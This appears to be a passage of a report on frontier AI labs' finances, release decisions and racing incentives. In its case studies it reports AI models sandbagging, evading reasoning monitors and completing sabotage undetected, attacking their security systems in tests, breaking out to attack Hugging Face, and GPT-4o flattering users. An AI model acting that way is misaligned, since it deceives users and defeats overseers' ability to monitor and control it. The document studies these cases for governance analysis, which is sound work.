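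Anthropic's compute commitments are much larger than its reserves. Reported totals vary widely because the October 2026 prospectus left the overall figure blank, and journalists and analysts added up different parts of it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) starts from the leases and includes an estimate for chips that Google will supply later. In November, the company published a fuller figure, reported in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

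| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Future leases for compute and infrastructure, lasting one to 20 years | Hoffman and colleagues; Forlini |
| $542–567 billion | Those leases, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of Google chips for 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases, about 70% of it non-cancellable | Tully |
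| About $800 billion | A rough total of all compute commitments in the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, in the filing of 10 November | EconoTimes |

The amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some contracts twice. The $417 billion covers leases, while the two largest totals also include purchases such as minimum payments for cloud services. Anthropic probably signed most of the $417 billion in leases during 2026. Forlini describes them as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but Global Data Center Hub found only about $50 billion of leases waiting to start on that date.

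The November total is the best one to use, although it appears to leave out the estimate for Google's later chips. Adding that estimate would bring the cost of Anthropic's plans to more than $1 trillion.

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace, but the company has almost twice that amount in cash. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030. If the payments from October 2027 through 2030 were spread evenly, they would average about $117 billion a year, nearly 50% more than its annual rate of sales in October. Anthropic can therefore make the first year's payments without growing, but it would have to grow to make the later ones.

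### OpenAI's commitments and funding

OpenAI made its largest commitments earlier. Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when it expected to end the year with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. The commitments included $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and a reported $300 billion from Oracle. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and the later one is a spending target rather than a sum of contracts, so they do not show that OpenAI cancelled more than half its plans.

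OpenAI has relied more heavily than Anthropic on investors to cover its losses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, repeats The Information's figures for the first quarter of 2026, which put OpenAI's revenue at about $5.7 billion and imply an operating loss of around $7 billion.

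In March 2026 OpenAI completed a funding round of $122 billion, which valued it at $852 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank pledged most of the money. Amazon made much of its share conditional, so the size of a funding round can overstate how much cash a lab has.

### Selling shares to the public

Few private investors can invest sums this large, which is one reason the labs have turned to the stock market. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026, a record until Anthropic's offering in November.

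Anthropic had to bargain over the price of its IPO. In early autumn, people in the market were discussing a valuation of about $2 trillion. AI shares then fell, and large investors pressed for a valuation closer to $1 trillion (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO*). A draft that briefly reached the banks offered shares at up to $80. Anthropic called the draft's pricing details inaccurate within hours, and its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set a range of $70 to $78 a share. The top of that range valued the company at about $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*).

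Demand was stronger than the range implied. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, and they closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). About 980 million shares were sold in the offering, so pricing them at that day's close would have raised nearly $14 billion more. On the same day, the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows because of worries about AI. A lab that needed to raise money in a worse week might have had to accept a much lower price or wait.

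OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. Parekh wrote in June 2026 that it had filed for an offering, and Stan reports that it plans to go public in 2027. A filing does not oblige a company to sell, so OpenAI can still delay if market conditions worsen. Altman told the news site Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, but he stands to benefit if investors believe it.

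### An illustrative bet on demand

In this invented example, a lab has revenue of $60 billion this year and forecasts $180 billion next year. The chief executive contracts for $120 billion of compute for next year, planning to use half for research and half for customers. Each dollar of compute that serves customers can support three dollars of sales.

If revenue reaches $180 billion, the lab has $60 billion left for salaries and other costs after paying for compute. If revenue reaches only $90 billion, the lab has still grown by half, which would be an excellent year for most companies. But it owes $30 billion more for compute than it has earned, before paying salaries. Half of the chips it reserved for customers are idle. It could give them to researchers, which brings in no money, or rent them out, though weak demand for AI would probably lower the rent too. Otherwise the chief executive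 has to ask investors for at least $30 billion just after missing the forecast by half.

If the lab had bought only $60 billion of compute and divided it the same way, it could serve at most $90 billion of sales. If customers wanted $180 billion, it would lose half of that business, mostly to rivals. Its researchers would also have half the compute they had planned for. The lab could meet all the demand by moving every chip out of research, but then it would stop developing its next model.

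| Compute bought | Customers want $180 billion | Customers want $90 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | $60 billion left | $30 billion short |
| $60 billion | $30 billion left, $90 billion of sales lost | $30 billion left |

If these were the only two outcomes and the lab cared only about next year's surplus, the larger purchase would be the better bet when the chance of high demand was above two in three. If *p* is that chance, the larger purchase leaves an average surplus of 60*p* − 30(1 − *p*) billion dollars, which exceeds the smaller purchase's certain $30 billion when *p* is greater than 2/3.

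Real chief executives have to look further ahead. Buying more compute lowers the risk of permanently losing customers to a rival and falling behind in research, but it raises the risk of running out of money, from which a lab may never recover.

### What Amodei and Altman have said about the risk

Amodei described the same dilemma at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, saying that buying too little could send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. According to EconoTimes, he said the company plans around a forecast near the 10th percentile, a level of growth it expects to beat about nine times in ten. In the example above, if $90 billion were the 10th-percentile forecast, a lab following this rule could not sign a $120 billion contract unless it had enough in reserve to cover the gap.

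In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy if it bought $1 trillion worth of compute expecting $1 trillion in revenue and took in only $800 billion.

Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that a shortage would also be more dangerous to the company. He said it was already limiting its customers' use and holding back features because it lacked chips. He was answering critics after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might back the company's borrowing, a remark she then withdrew. Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things badly wrong.

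Anthropic has since moved somewhat towards Altman's view. It told investors that demand for its models had consistently exceeded its supply of compute, and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments grew almost fivefold in the first half of 2026, from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion, and it signed far more after that. This may still fit Amodei's rule, because the company's prospects improved greatly over the same months. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing Anthropic's low forecast for the years after 2027, when the payments grow.

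### Suppliers who are also shareholders and rivals

Amazon and Google were set to own more than a quarter of Anthropic between them after its share sale, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, which is also an investor. It must pay these amounts whether or not it uses the computing capacity. All three companies are also Anthropic's customers and make their own AI models. Nvidia, whose chips most of the labs depend on, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI and also publishes models.

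These arrangements give the supplier a customer who has promised to stay for years and a stake in that customer's success, and they give the lab money and chips together. In April 2026, for example, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Parekh reports that when Anthropic sold shares in November, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other companies that make chips or memory arranged to buy $26 billion worth alongside the public.

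Part of the suppliers' investment therefore comes back to them as sales. This is not fraud, and the chips and customers are real, but it makes demand harder for outsiders to judge. It also spreads the damage if a lab fails. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of Amazon's contracted cloud work. A supplier that exposed would lose both its investment and one of its largest customers, so it might ease the terms rather than force a struggling lab into bankruptcy.

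Suppliers also lend to the labs. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of possible financing for Anthropic from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic adds the interest on Broadcom's notes to the debt instead of paying it in cash. At 9%, Anthropic would owe about $1.54 after five years for each dollar borrowed.

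Buying compute from rivals carries other risks. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are scarce, and could learn about its plans from its orders. Its deals with SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, make it dependent on a company whose own lab competes with it. The original contract, from May 2026, let either side leave with 90 days' notice. That protects Anthropic if its demand falls, but also lets SpaceX take back the chips.

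Anthropic reduces this dependence by dividing its work among several suppliers, using software that moves jobs between different kinds of chip. It has also begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that other companies run for it, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. That gives it more control, but also more of the risk if demand falls short. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft in 2025, when close to half of all its costs were payments to Microsoft, which was also one of its largest shareholders.

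### What investors can and cannot demand

Investors have the most influence before they hand over their money. They can refuse a lab's valuation, as they did when Anthropic hoped for $2 trillion, or pay in instalments. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and Amazon linked up to $20 billion of its April investment to milestones. Such terms may affect a chief executive more than a shareholder vote would, because the lab could lose its next payment if a product is late.

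The lab can set limits in return. Amazon's agreement caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%, and the suppliers' shares mostly carry no votes.

Once Anthropic's shares are trading, investors can expect regular financial reports and can sue if the company misleads them. They cannot order it to release a model or meet a sales target, but they can sell their shares. If enough investors sell, the share price falls, which makes raising more money more expensive and reduces the wealth of employees whom rivals are trying to hire.

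Lenders, landlords and cloud companies have a stronger claim on a lab's money than its shareholders do. A public benefit corporation may put its mission ahead of its shareholders' profits, but it still has to pay its bills. Anthropic's directors could give up a year's profit for the sake of safety, but the company would still owe Amazon and Google that year's minimum payments.

### Whether fixed costs push labs to release and sell

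Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its contractual commitments. Kahn notes that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services as of June 2026, little more than 1% of the commitments the company reported in November. Anthropic is offering discounts to persuade more customers to sign multi-year contracts. Until they do, most of the money for compute has to come from customers who are free to leave.

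Customers can also leave quickly. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong new model from OpenAI, though he also mentions seasonal effects. If he is right, falling behind can affect a lab with heavy fixed costs within three months, which gives its chief executive a strong reason to hurry the next release.

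This is good evidence of an incentive, but no public document shows that Anthropic released a model early to meet a payment. While customers want more than it can serve, the company can hold back a new model and still sell nearly all its capacity. The share sale also took its cash to more than $200 billion, close to three times what it owes in the first 12 months, so Amodei could postpone a release by several months without missing a payment. The pressure would be much greater if new data centres opened just as demand weakened, as in the $90 billion case above.

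Labs reply that revenue pays for safety work. Anthropic argued in a 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that researchers need access to the most capable models to study some of their dangers, and those models cost too much for a small institute to build. A lab without sales would depend even more on its investors and have little influence over its rivals.

Sales can pay for safety research, but a lab can earn a great deal and still spend little of it on safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, after the team's leaders had resigned, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly during that time. A director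 who is told that sales pay for safety should ask how much compute the safety researchers requested last year and how much they got.

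## Deciding whether to release a model

A lab earns nothing from a new model until it releases it, and by then it has already paid for the compute used to build it. The chief executive has to decide whether the lab knows enough about the model to let other people use it, and on what terms. Most frontier labs include a procedure for this decision in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps from the first tests to the final decision.

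### Testing the model

OpenAI tests its frontier models for three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each kind has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it creates a new route. For example, a model that helped a novice make a known biological weapon would be High, while a model that helped an expert develop a dangerous new one would be Critical. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

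Staff start with automated tests and choose in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request and give it the best tools available, because an attacker might find a way round the refusals. OpenAI still treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since people often discover how to get more out of a model after its release. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model can do this, OpenAI has to find a test that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of its abilities.

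The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, senior staff who judge whether the model has reached a threshold. The group can ask for slower studies first, such as having experts attack the model or testing whether it helps people in a real laboratory.

Test scores often don't settle whether to release a model. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model could not, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that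 out.

### Safeguards and internal advice

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, because it could do serious damage from inside the lab. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each one, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains.

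Some protections guard against people misusing the model. OpenAI can give access only to customers it trusts, watch for suspicious requests, or train the model to refuse harmful ones. Other protections guard against the model causing harm on its own. OpenAI can cut off the model's internet access, use another AI system to monitor it, or require a person to approve its actions.

After reading both reports, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests or recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a narrower release, but it cannot block a release. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The company's leaders can also decide without waiting for the group. The group's influence therefore depends heavily on whether the chief executive wants its advice. Employees can ask for a summary of the test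 results and the group's recommendation, which would make it harder for Altman to overrule the group quietly.

### The chief executive's decision and the board's review

Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. He can approve the release, reject it or attach conditions. He is also responsible for funding the safety work, so the person who judges whether the testing was sufficient also controls the testers' budget.

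The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation can demand information and reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever held up a release. He later testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that he also said the company had not resisted.

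This is good evidence that the committee has real power, although the public does not know which models it delayed or why. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. Without staff, the directors have to rely mostly on information from the people whose decisions they are reviewing.

### Publishing the results and watching the model

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests, the results and the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers false statements, deception of users, resistance to attempts to bypass the safeguards, and how well OpenAI can monitor the model's reasoning. The section on the dangerous capabilities listed in OpenAI's safety framework begins only on page 71. The card also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo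 Research, a safety organisation. A chief executive should read past the summary to the results that worried the testers.

OpenAI has a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published them on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down", partly because it makes consulting outside experts optional. But the newer document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. It also requires OpenAI to record why it finds a model's risks acceptable and what might change that conclusion.

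That record matters after launch, when staff monitor how people use the model. At least every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update the report on its most capable models. It may also have to repeat the release decision when it puts an existing model into a new product. On 29 September 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", a set of always-on agents that use the model.

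### How the other labs divide the decision

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee who oversees the policy. Dario Amodei therefore shares the decision with a colleague, while Altman has only advisers. But Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, is also one of the seven founders who share control of the company, so he is hardly an independent check.

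Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping an earlier commitment to pause in some circumstances. Along with a system card for each new model, it now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models it has deployed. A report covering all the models can reveal dangers that a review of one model would miss. But Anthropic may launch a model between reports, so it also needs to update its assessment when a new model changes the risk.

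Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The trustees also receive regular briefings. They can stop a release only through the directors they appoint.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They found that Google DeepMind left many of its commitments to its own discretion. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI said it might shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which lets the company decide which risks are justifiable. DeepSeek had not published a framework.

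| Lab | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | The Foundation's safety committee can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Staff, and sometimes outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board oversees management; the trust can request an outside review |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety staff | Google's internal governance bodies | No board committee with a clear role in releases |
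| Meta | Company leaders, and outside experts where relevant | A leadership team | No board committee with a clear role in releases |
| xAI | No standing advisory group | Not clearly stated | No board committee with a clear role in releases |

The last three rows describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025. In practice, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Musk have the last word.

### How the frameworks scored

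Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons and quotations for each score, and other team members checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other 11 would have scored 54%.

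The companies did much better on their rules for deciding whether to proceed with developing or releasing a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among six that scored 75%, while xAI scored 10%. But most companies had no senior executive dedicated to risk, and none scored more than 50% for clearly committing to halt if safeguards proved inadequate. All 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

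Most of the companies have therefore written down how they will reach a decision, but few have given anyone the job of arguing against a release. A good score doesn't prove that a company follows its rules or that its thresholds are sensible, because the researchers assessed only the published frameworks. They scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

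### Choices between yes and no

A chief executive who is unsure about a model can delay it. Hale (2026) reports in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 in late September 2026. A delay gives testers more time, but it helps only if they know what they need to learn. Otherwise the chief executive will face the same decision a month later with little new evidence and probably more pressure from customers.

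The lab can also release the model to a few customers first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations before extending it to paying customers, and kept its strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. This kept those capabilities from most attackers, but also from many people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would block some legitimate security work.

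The lab can also make the model less capable in dangerous areas by removing some material from the training data or trying to remove what the model has already learned. This may also make it worse at legitimate science. Stronger safeguards, such as closer monitoring, preserve more of the model's abilities but use more compute. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring of internal training and testing added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

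Finally, the lab can keep the model for its own use. This still carries risk, because an internal model may have access to the lab's code, credentials and networks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Keeping a model in-house also gives the lab an advantage that its competitors and the public cannot see.

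### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had done well in the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers had told OpenAI that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for flattery, and it relied on the favourable results. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found it too flattering, and that OpenAI chose this version partly because it made users more likely to come back to ChatGPT. OpenAI has not said publicly who made the final decision.

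By Sunday 27 April, managers could see that the release had gone wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted that the release had been "the wrong call". It said it would test for flattery in future and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when other results looked good.

OpenAI had published its revised Preparedness Framework ten days before the update, but the framework would not have helped, because flattery was not one of the dangers it covered. The decision to release the update looks clearly wrong now, though OpenAI could reverse it quickly because it had not published the model's weights.

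### Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write programs that exploited such flaws.

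Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations instead, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to groups that maintain widely used software. It offered up to $100 million of free use so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision under the RSP, but Anthropic said the policy did not require it to hold the model back.

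The decision gave defenders a useful but short head start. Four months later, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Bloomberg also reported in April that, despite the limits on access, a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's contractors.

Anthropic also had to decide which organisations to protect first. Large technology companies could start repairing their systems immediately, while a hospital or small business outside the programme had to wait for its suppliers. The limited release was still probably better than giving attackers the model on the same day. However, it is only weak evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice revenue for safety, because compute was so scarce that the company could sell most of its capacity anyway.

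### OpenAI's release of Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any category. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that rating. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

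OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and used them to run commands on the computer running the browser. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

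OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own. It gave both models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This was encouraging, though good behaviour in a test does not prove that a model will behave well elsewhere.

Other results gave OpenAI a reason to wait. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released on 3 September, disclosed that the model was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stressed that staff had told the model to evade monitoring in most of these tests, and that Astra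 generally broke fewer safety rules than Sol. But OpenAI was relying on monitoring as one of the safeguards to justify the release.

OpenAI also had no settled standard for a Critical model. Under its Preparedness Framework, it was supposed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated it when it rated Astra Critical, and argues that the company was improvising. OpenAI accepted costly delays and publicly explained many of its new precautions, but it was writing the standard for Astra while deciding whether Astra met it, with a launch approaching.

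Altman or his delegate had to approve the release, but the Safety and Security Committee has the final say on models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a report by the news site TechCrunch. The committee evidently allowed the release, but OpenAI's four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September do not describe its review, so outsiders cannot tell what the committee asked for or whether any member objected.

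Six days after the release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices.

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra is stronger on misuse than on control of the model, because in tests its refusals improved greatly but the company could monitor its reasoning less well. The effects of the release are also harder to judge than those of the GPT-4o update, because a rare and catastrophic failure might not appear for months, whereas millions of people could notice GPT-4o's flattery within days.

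### Signs of a bad decision process

A fixed launch date can turn safety testing into a formality. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. A chief executive can reduce this pressure by announcing the date only after the testers have finished.

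A lab can have a good reason for finishing its tests late. In 2024 Anthropic completed a set of tests three days after its own deadline because its staff wanted to improve them, and the extra days probably made the results better. Anthropic disclosed the delay, but then extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six. That longer interval is harder to defend if models improve faster than the lab tests them.

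Changes to the rules just before a launch also deserve suspicion. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against certain sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic called the revision minor and published it, and the original requirement may have been unrealistic. But a lab that is about to break a rule can always find a reason to call it too strict. A sensible precaution would be to apply any relaxation only from the next model onward, unless the board approves an exception.

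xAI's case looks worse. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, left the thresholds out. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, a document like a system card, despite having committed to share its test results.

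A chief executive may have good reasons to overrule safety advice, since testers can be too cautious and delay has drawbacks too. Before the launch, the chief executive should write down those reasons, the strongest objection, and the evidence that would make the lab withdraw the model. OpenAI keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, but the Preparedness Framework does not specifically require Altman to explain in writing why he rejected the group's advice. If it did, the board could compare his reasons with what happened after the release.

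## Setting the pace of development and keeping safety promises

A chief executive sets a lab's pace by deciding when to start the next pretraining run, how much compute to give it, how soon staff may use a new model in their own research, and when to sell that model. Moving more slowly gives the lab more time to test its models and fix its security, but also gives rivals time to catch up.

The head of a lab who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast has no good option. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers, researchers and its influence over the other labs, while one that keeps up adds to the danger.

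### The race as a two-company game

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, offers a simple model of this choice. Suppose labs A and B must each slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for A and then for B, counting everything each lab cares about.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
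| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B slows down, lab A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is one point better in both cases, so A races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not solve it, because each lab still gains by breaking its word.

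Labs can find it easier to cooperate when they face the same choice with every new generation of models. Suppose each lab slows down until the other races, then races in every round after that. A lab that cheats gains one point at once and loses two in every later round. If *p* is the chance that each round leads to another, the expected loss is 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which exceeds the gain when *p* is above one third. This works only if the labs notice cheating quickly and one round of cheating isn't enough to win the race outright.

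### When racing alone is dangerous for the racer

A lab that rushes to build superintelligence might lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else. The second table reflects this risk by lowering the score for racing alone to 3 and raising the score for slowing together to 4.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A now does best by doing whatever Lab B does. If both slow down, neither gains by breaking the agreement, but if both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone. They can therefore keep racing even though neither wants to.

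A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow down. If that chance is *q*, slowing down scores 4*q* on average and racing scores 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, so slowing down is better when *q* is above one half. A lab that thinks its rival is 60% likely to slow down should slow down too, and one that puts the chance at 40% should race, even though both labs want the same outcome. An outside inspector who could confirm that B had stopped a training run might change A's decision, whereas in the first game no amount of trust would have changed it.

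Trust is harder with more labs. If lab A has four rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four slow down is 41%. If a single racing rival were enough to spoil the agreement, A would then race too.

### Which assumptions people dispute

People who disagree about how dangerous the next models will be are in effect disagreeing about which table applies. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. He thinks the top labs need a comfortable lead to take expensive precautions, and that if they paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.

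The mathematician Olle Häggström takes nearly the opposite position in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. If he is right about the danger, the scores for racing in both tables are far too high. If a race between the two labs is worse for A than falling behind, A should slow down even if B does not.

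The score of 0 for slowing down alone is also disputed. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a pause that would harm the lab much less. The lab would define the pause itself, stop research on capabilities, and move the staff to products and to alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. It would resume training if no rival paused too. Raising the score for slowing alone from 0 to 0.5 in the second table lowers the trust A needs from one half to one third.

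Irving also doubts that a conditional promise is easier to obtain than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do.

Irving was answering the writer Scott Alexander, who had criticised the demand that labs "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander supports a global pause, but if that fails he wants the more careful labs to build a lead and use it for safety work at the last moment. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) that this amounts to the plan of people who simply want their own side to win. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on those who keep building something that might kill everyone.

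Alexander's plan also requires a lead long enough to be useful. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique (CA23, 2026), estimates that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month. Few of the safety problems that matter at that stage are likely to be solved in a month, so a chief executive who justifies racing this way should be able to tell the board how long the lead is and what the lab would do with it.

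### Anthropic's promise to pause

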